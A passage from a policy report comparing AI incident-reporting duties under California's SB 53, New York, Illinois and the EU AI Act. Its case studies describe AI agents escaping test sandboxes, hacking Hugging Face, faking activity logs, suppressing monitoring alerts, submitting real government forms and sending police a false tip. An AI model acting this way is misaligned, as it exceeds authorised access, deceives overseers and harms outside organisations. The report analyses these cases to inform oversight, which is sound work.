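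METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore could not examine most of the grounds for these conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is genuine, and it would also make a lab reluctant to send the same evidence to a government body that might leak it. METR was still able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

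Preparing material for an outsider can also reveal problems that the lab has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in August, staff assembling records for METR found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records the search had missed. The company widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

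## Incident reporting duties in US state law and the EU AI Act

Anthropic chose what METR could read, and no law required it to show METR anything. But California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require labs to report certain events to government, although the New York and Illinois duties do not begin until 1 January 2027.

### What counts as an incident in California

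California's rules are in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident. The law recognises four kinds.

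1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

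A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

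Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone is harmed, a limit that was a concession to the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, explains that legislators had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

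The definition of an incident is now narrower than the law's stated purpose. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted reports to help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged in AI models. But a lab that discovers such a capability in a test does not have to report it as an incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. A drug company, by contrast, must report on suspicion.

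The fourth kind has limits too. Suppose a model doing routine programming inside a lab switches off the tool that records its actions and hides what it did. The lab must report this if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but would not have to report the same behaviour in a test of whether the model would disable monitoring. The exception makes sense, since labs might otherwise test less. But the lab also makes the first judgement about whether the risk is materially higher, as Boeing did with its cockpit alert.

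### Reports and quarterly summaries

A lab must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the lab's internal use of a model. The lab may amend the report later but doesn't have to. These details can alert an official to the incident but aren't enough to check the lab's account.

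The law has a second channel that suits early risk signals better, because developers can use it to describe a danger before it has hurt anyone. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The legislature dropped a plan to make these assessments public, and only officials with a specific need may see the summaries.

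This channel is slow, however. A lab that finds a problem the day after sending a summary may not have to mention it for three months. Cal OES must review incident reports, and the state may pass them to the federal government, but the law doesn't explicitly extend either provision to the summaries.

### Protection for labs and their staff

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries and whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't restrict how they can be used. The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under the law, may use a lab's report against it, and a private plaintiff may try to obtain the report through a court. CIRCIA protects reports of cyber incidents much more strongly. In the decision rule, SB 53 reduces C, the competitive cost of reporting, but does little about p, the chance of a legal loss.

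SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, only for large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

The whistleblower rules are broader than the reporting duty. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority over the matter. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

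A lab may not punish the employee for the disclosure or use a contract to prevent it. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Late amendments removed the protection for contractors, and employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

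An engineer who tells CAISI about a dangerous test result could therefore be legally protected, even though the lab has no duty to report that result as an incident. The engineer would still have to be confident that the danger was specific and substantial, and would be taking a personal risk to give a warning that the company could have given itself.

### New York and Illinois

The reporting rules in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are in *Section 1422* (2026). Illinois passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both states copied California's four kinds of incident, its 24-hour rule for imminent danger and its quarterly summaries. They differ on the points below.

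| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
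| Who else may receive a report | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other governmental entities | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First anonymised summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

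Small differences in wording could change a deadline by more than a week. Suppose that on 1 March a lab's staff see records that would persuade a reasonable person that an incident has occurred, but managers don't formally reach that conclusion until 10 March. In Illinois the report is due on 4 March. In New York the lab could argue that the word "or" gives it until 13 March. In California the deadline is 16 March if discovery means staff seeing the records, and 25 March if it means managers reaching their conclusion.

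In Illinois, every report goes directly to the official who can sue the lab. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, and California may do so. In all three states, a cautious lawyer will probably assume that the enforcer will read the report. None of them has a separation comparable to the one between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff.

New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for more detail after an incident without waiting for a new law. California requires a yearly review of which models and developers its law should cover, but not of what counts as an incident.

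Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, points out that New York has no whistleblower rules. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel, though the comparison presents Illinois's as an advance on California. Illinois's law also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports under "Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

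California, New York and Illinois can each let labs follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report. California and Illinois could accept a federal rule under which they receive no reports, though Illinois would do so only if the rule also required independent audits.

### Amendments up to December 2026

California's reporting rules appear to be unchanged. The legal database Counsel Stack showed the original wording in May 2026. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

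On 18 November the California governor's office published recommendations that include broader incident reporting and an emergency power to order a model's immediate shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies them partly by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms. SB 53 probably does not require developers to report such an escape unless it injured someone or involved serious deception.

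A broader duty would close this gap. But a shutdown power would give a lab more to lose by reporting, as federal interventions in model releases already do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise concludes that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A later state Senate bill would amend it again, including its penalties section. On 24 October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still showed the April version of the Act's transparency rules. Illinois does not appear to have amended SB 315 since enacting it.

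### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that this includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.

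The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader than the American one in one respect, because it covers serious harm to even one person, whether or not the lab has lost control of its model. But it has no equivalent of the fourth kind of incident in the American definition, so a model's deception does not count as a serious incident unless it leads to harm.

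The Act does not define "undue delay". The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that labs can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
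| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the lab becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. A lab has twice as long to report a death as a theft of model weights, probably because stolen weights can spread within days, whereas it may take longer to find out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

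Under the Code, a lab must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must cover the chain of events, the lab's response and the root causes, so the AI Office should learn much more than an American state would.

In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still binds Meta, but Meta can argue about what "undue delay" means.

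### Confidentiality and enforcement in the EU

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information in the reports it receives. It doesn't stop the Commission from using a report in enforcement, and the AI Office both receives the reports and supervises the labs.

The Code states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". This clause is meant to reassure labs, but like the similar one in the US drug rules, it doesn't keep a report out of court.

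The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

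The EU's larger fines give labs a much stronger reason to report. Suppose a lab with a turnover of €10 billion thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that anyone will discover an incident it hasn't reported. The maximum EU fine would be €300 million, so the expected penalty for not reporting (qF in the decision rule) would be at most €30 million. For a first violation in any of the three states, it would be at most $100,000.

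The chance of discovery depends partly on staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Insiders may also help. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), written for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

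### Four invented events

The table shows how each law applies to the same four events, assuming that the New York and Illinois laws are already in force and that the lab has signed the EU Code.

| Event | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker copies a model's weights, with no known misuse so far | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A test shows that a model can guide a novice in making a pathogen | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report |
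| A model disables a monitoring tool during routine work and hides this from the lab | Report within 15 days if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours on the same condition | No incident report unless serious harm follows |
| A user takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice and suffers liver failure | No report | No report | Report within 15 days of learning of the model's likely role |

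A lab that operates in all these places would have to report three of the four events, but none of them in every jurisdiction. The state laws cover the deception, and the EU rules cover the theft and the injury. For a lab that hasn't signed the Code, the theft is the least certain of the EU entries because the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The lab would have to decide whether copying a file counts as serious harm to property.

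The discovery of a dangerous capability is the clearest example of an early risk signal, and the one event that no regime treats as an incident. The authorities might still learn of it in other ways. In the United States, the finding could appear in a quarterly summary if the lab uses the model internally. A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, though Illinois's penalties and deadlines for this are too new to have been tested. In the EU, a lab that has signed the Code must describe the model's risks in a report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market.

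These routes depend on the lab's schedule. If the lab makes its discovery in January and plans to release the model in June, the AI Office may not hear of the discovery for months. If the lab abandons the model, the AI Office may never hear of the discovery, although another lab may be close to building a model with the same ability.

The Code requires labs to consider near misses when they identify risks, and a lab may have to update its report on the model after a near miss. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), this requirement comes only from the Code, because the Act doesn't mention near misses.

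### Reports received so far

No authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page through which labs and members of the public can report, gives no figures. California's first anonymised summary, due from January 2027, should provide some. As with ASRS, a low number wouldn't mean that incidents are rare, especially since California's definition excludes many events.

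The EU has received at least one formal report. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported a serious incident in which its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, doubts that the Act required this report, because nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. He suggests that the Code's clause about wrongdoing made it easier to report an ambiguous case, and that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad after OpenAI publicly promised to disclose more.

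Both explanations are plausible, and so is fear of the new fines. The case suggests that a lab will sometimes report more than it has to. It is unclear whether the report was early, because the Commission hasn't disclosed when it received it. The agents had been active on the wiki since the spring, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about them for weeks before the company said anything in public.

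OpenAI also told the AI Office about its models' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). That article argues that the Act covered this breach but may not cover future ones.

None of the four laws sends reports directly to an AI safety institute. California and Illinois may but need not forward an incident report to the federal government, which includes CAISI. New York may share with "other governmental entities", which might include UK AISI. The EU can share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI is a regulator. The EU is the only one of the four jurisdictions where the body that receives a report can also examine the model, because the AI Office has its own testers.

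## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach injured nobody. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about it, but no American law clearly required a report, so most of what the public knows comes from the two companies' accounts and the lawsuit that followed. These sources show in unusual detail what OpenAI knew, whom it told, and what happened to it afterwards.

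### Who knew, and when

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that supplies most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent in training exchanges messages with other agents and reaches the internet, both against the rules | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue | OpenAI's incident responders |
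| 5 and 6 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, shut it down, and report a flaw to the software's developer | The responders and the developer |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 July | The models break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not whose models were responsible |
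| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI still doesn't know its own models' role |
| 20 July | After a new alert at OpenAI, the companies compare evidence and find they are investigating the same incident | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had powered the attack. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that the company had gone to the local police before it found out. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI had heard about the breach.

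Little is public about what OpenAI told officials. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it doesn't name them or give dates. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing. OpenAI seems not to have said publicly whether it told CAISI, with which it has a testing agreement. There is also no public sign that it filed a report with California.

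The events of 5 July are the closest thing in this record to an early risk signal. OpenAI's agents had taken over part of the company's own network, six days before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the developer the next day, since the security industry has well-established ways of doing that. No account mentions OpenAI warning anyone outside the company about how the models had behaved.

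One reason is that the leaders handling the July incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Legal protection would not have solved this problem, just as it would not have solved the problem of Roche's 80,000 unprocessed reports.

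A government office probably could not have prevented the breach even if it had received a report on 6 July. But an official might at least have asked why OpenAI was about to restart the tests.

### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement explains which part of the definition the breach did not meet.

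*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already examined the law's definition of a critical safety incident in July. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so they do not cover the breach. The fourth, deception of the developer, counts only if it meets several conditions at once.

One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which may be deception. But they may have used every means available without hiding anything, and the facts public in July did not show which. A month later METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, published a joint report after OpenAI allowed them to investigate. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents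 had faked parts of their activity logs. The argument for deception is therefore stronger now than when Arnold and Llerena wrote or when Snow testified.

The law also requires that the deception happened outside a test designed to produce it. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, since the exception covers only tests meant to elicit "this behavior".

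The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Models that can hack without human direction could do more damage, but Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI also increase the potential for damage. The breach had limited costs and caused no injuries, which falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI itself has called the breach a "warning shot". A regulator who wanted a report could have made a reasonable case for one.

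Arnold and Llerena object more generally that the definition is circular, because nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how far the risk has risen, without the information a report is supposed to provide.

Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have added little. OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after its public announcement. The report could also have been less detailed than the announcement. If the takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July had counted as an incident, the deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended.

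Some legislators blame changes to the bills. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the same of the version the legislature originally passed, and says OpenAI was among those who lobbied to weaken it. Both are defending their own bills. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53 at all.

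### Wider triggers, fuller reports

Arnold and Llerena would make companies report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. This includes unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody was harmed. Arnold and Llerena also want the law to focus on companies' internal models, which tend to be more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

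These triggers would very probably have covered the takeover of 5 July. But they are vague, and people could easily disagree about whether an event was "unexpected". Arnold and Llerena partly address this by letting an agency refine the list through regulation and by keeping the reports for these broad categories short.

For serious cases, they want reports to answer questions such as these:

- How hard was it for the models to escape, and what instructions and incentives did they have?
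- How long did the company take to detect the breach, stop it and warn those affected?
- Had it seen similar incidents before?
- When will it restart the models, and with what safeguards?

OpenAI would have had to disclose the signals from May, June and early July to answer the question about earlier incidents. Instead, it published its detailed account of them voluntarily, 36 days after its first announcement. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also notes that policymakers were depending on voluntary disclosure, and suggests that Congress ask whether OpenAI had rules for telling the authorities and whether it followed them.

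Arnold and Llerena try to limit the work of reporting. A company that is still containing an incident could send a brief notice and explain later, and routine matters could wait for a periodic report. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that must report whatever an assessment finds can otherwise avoid reporting by assessing less.

Their last proposal is to send reports to people who can use them. They argue that a state emergency office has little ability to judge a national security risk, and they criticise state laws that limit the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments. They would pass information to federal agencies and exchange it with the EU under confidentiality agreements. They also see UK AISI as a source of expertise for American officials.

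This would make reports more useful, but each additional recipient might also act against the company. Arnold and Llerena call for confidentiality and suggest that companies could sometimes submit anonymised, combined reports. They don't propose banning the use of reports in enforcement. In the decision rule, their plan would raise the penalty for silence but do little to lower p, the chance of a legal loss from reporting.

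### What other labs disclosed, and what OpenAI asked for

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reports that the two companies' systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. The timing suggests that a lab finds it easier to admit an incident after a competitor has admitted a worse one. Avin and colleagues described the opposite situation, a stalemate in which each developer waits for the others.

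When KQED published its story in late July, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not disclosed any comparable failures, though they may have had some. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company.

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

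The request covers the right stage of development, but its definition centres on harm to outsiders. The takeover of 5 July happened on OpenAI's own network, so it would count only if a regulator read the word "could" broadly. The proposal is also mainly about monitoring. A lab that monitors its models closely will find more early signals, but officials benefit only if the lab has to report them.

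Critics questioned OpenAI's motives, since the company had opposed Wiener's first bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, accepts that the safeguards may be necessary but warns that the cost of extra monitoring could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had itself told Newsom in 2025 that young companies often could not absorb compliance costs. OpenAI's advantage would be small if the new duties applied only to large developers, as many of SB 53's duties do.

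A Business Insider writer suggested another motive, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, mocked OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 but welcomed the request. He wrote that many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI. His response seems the most sensible, because the merits of the amendment don't depend on why OpenAI wants it.

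### Investigations and a lawsuit

On 31 July, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Members of a Senate subcommittee sent their own questions in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Mission Local reports that lawmakers' demands for key records have had little effect.

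California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards.

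On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

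The reported claims are under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He wants a judge to order changes, make the company give up profits from those practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant found responsible. The court could count violations differently, such as by misleading statement, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

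OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied in a statement to Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. In the published statement, he does not directly address the alleged refusal to give details.

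### Did OpenAI suffer for its candour?

A lawyer at another lab could read these events as a warning against disclosure. OpenAI announced its models' role a day after discovering it, though state law did not clearly require it to, and the state sued four months later. Boone reports that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October finding that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that companies that volunteered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

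However, the July announcement is a poor example of voluntary disclosure, because OpenAI's role would almost certainly have come out anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and gone to the police, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. In the decision rule, q, the chance of a penalty for silence, was therefore already high. The October finding is a better example because outsiders were much less likely to discover it.

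The opposite reading is that OpenAI got into trouble for saying too little. Within three days of the announcement, executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail (Forlini, 2026). When Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). The update mentioned four accounts on other services that OpenAI's models had used in the breach, and a few more from other tests (OpenAI, 2026). By 30 September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. The public learned from Reuters, not from OpenAI, that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki.

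OpenAI also limited what METR and Redwood could examine. Their investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if they did, other employees may now be more guarded with outside reviewers.

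Some of the growth in the numbers has an innocent explanation. A company that searches its old records will keep finding incidents, as Anthropic did when it prepared material for METR, so an honest first account can be incomplete. No court has tested Bonta's allegation that OpenAI withheld information.

Fuller disclosure might not have prevented the lawsuit. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". Some of the best public evidence for this claim comes from OpenAI's own report, which shows that staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July. Publishing those dates in July would have answered the critics who wanted more detail, but it would also have given Bonta this evidence a month earlier.

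The order of events can't show which reading is right. Bonta may have sued partly because OpenAI gave him so little information, but OpenAI may have held back because it expected a lawsuit. No comparable lab has had a similar breach and disclosed everything, or been caught by investigators hiding one. The court case may reveal what OpenAI withheld and why.

A rule like the FAA's ban on using ASRS reports in enforcement would have helped OpenAI very little. The company gave the count of more than 80 incidents to the attorney general, who enforces SB 53, and published most of the other evidence itself. It could have sent a list of those incidents to Cal OES instead, but nothing in SB 53 would have stopped the attorney general from using the list.

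## The US federal reporting process begun in October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that Anthropic had meant the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form on the department's website. It filed one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not hacked the department's systems. The episode did far less damage than the Hugging Face breach, but within about a day the White House demanded that every AI company report incidents.

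### Who heard, and when

Anthropic discovered the applications in late September. It contacted the State Department on 8 October and a White House task force at about the same time, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic wrote that it had notified each agency, but it named no organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

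In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder during a test that had it interact with randomly chosen websites, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to report it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip in late September. It reported the tip in early October, so a duty to report immediately could have saved a week or two at most. Better monitoring could have saved two months, and more than four in the case of the first visa application.

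Other labs have been slow to report incidents they had discovered. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its own investigation. A reporting duty and a known address for reports would have helped.

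### The demand of 9 October

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure with a statement to all AI companies. Its leaders wrote that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. They called this a national security obligation and said it was "not optional".

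They cited no law. Their statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the labs, apparently the White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September. The accord commits the signers to safety controls and outside audits. It is not legally binding, though President Trump has called it "morally binding". Fischer and Presta conclude that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. They also doubt that the main federal hacking law would apply, because it requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and in these cases the AI system acted by itself.

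The statement did not define a reportable incident, so a lab can't tell whether a blocked escape attempt or a worrying biological test result counts. It also did not name an office to receive reports. Curi and colleagues point out that it included no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

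A lab's lawyer still could not safely ignore the process, because in June the same administration had used export controls against Anthropic's models. The penalty for not reporting (F in the decision rule) might therefore be very large even without a reporting law. But a vague threat does little to get labs to report near misses that nobody else will ever hear about.

In the EU, where reporting is a legal duty, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The American task force could also ask for more detail, but it has identified no law that would require a company to provide it.

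### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI.

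| Official | Main job | Work on the task force |
|---|---|---|
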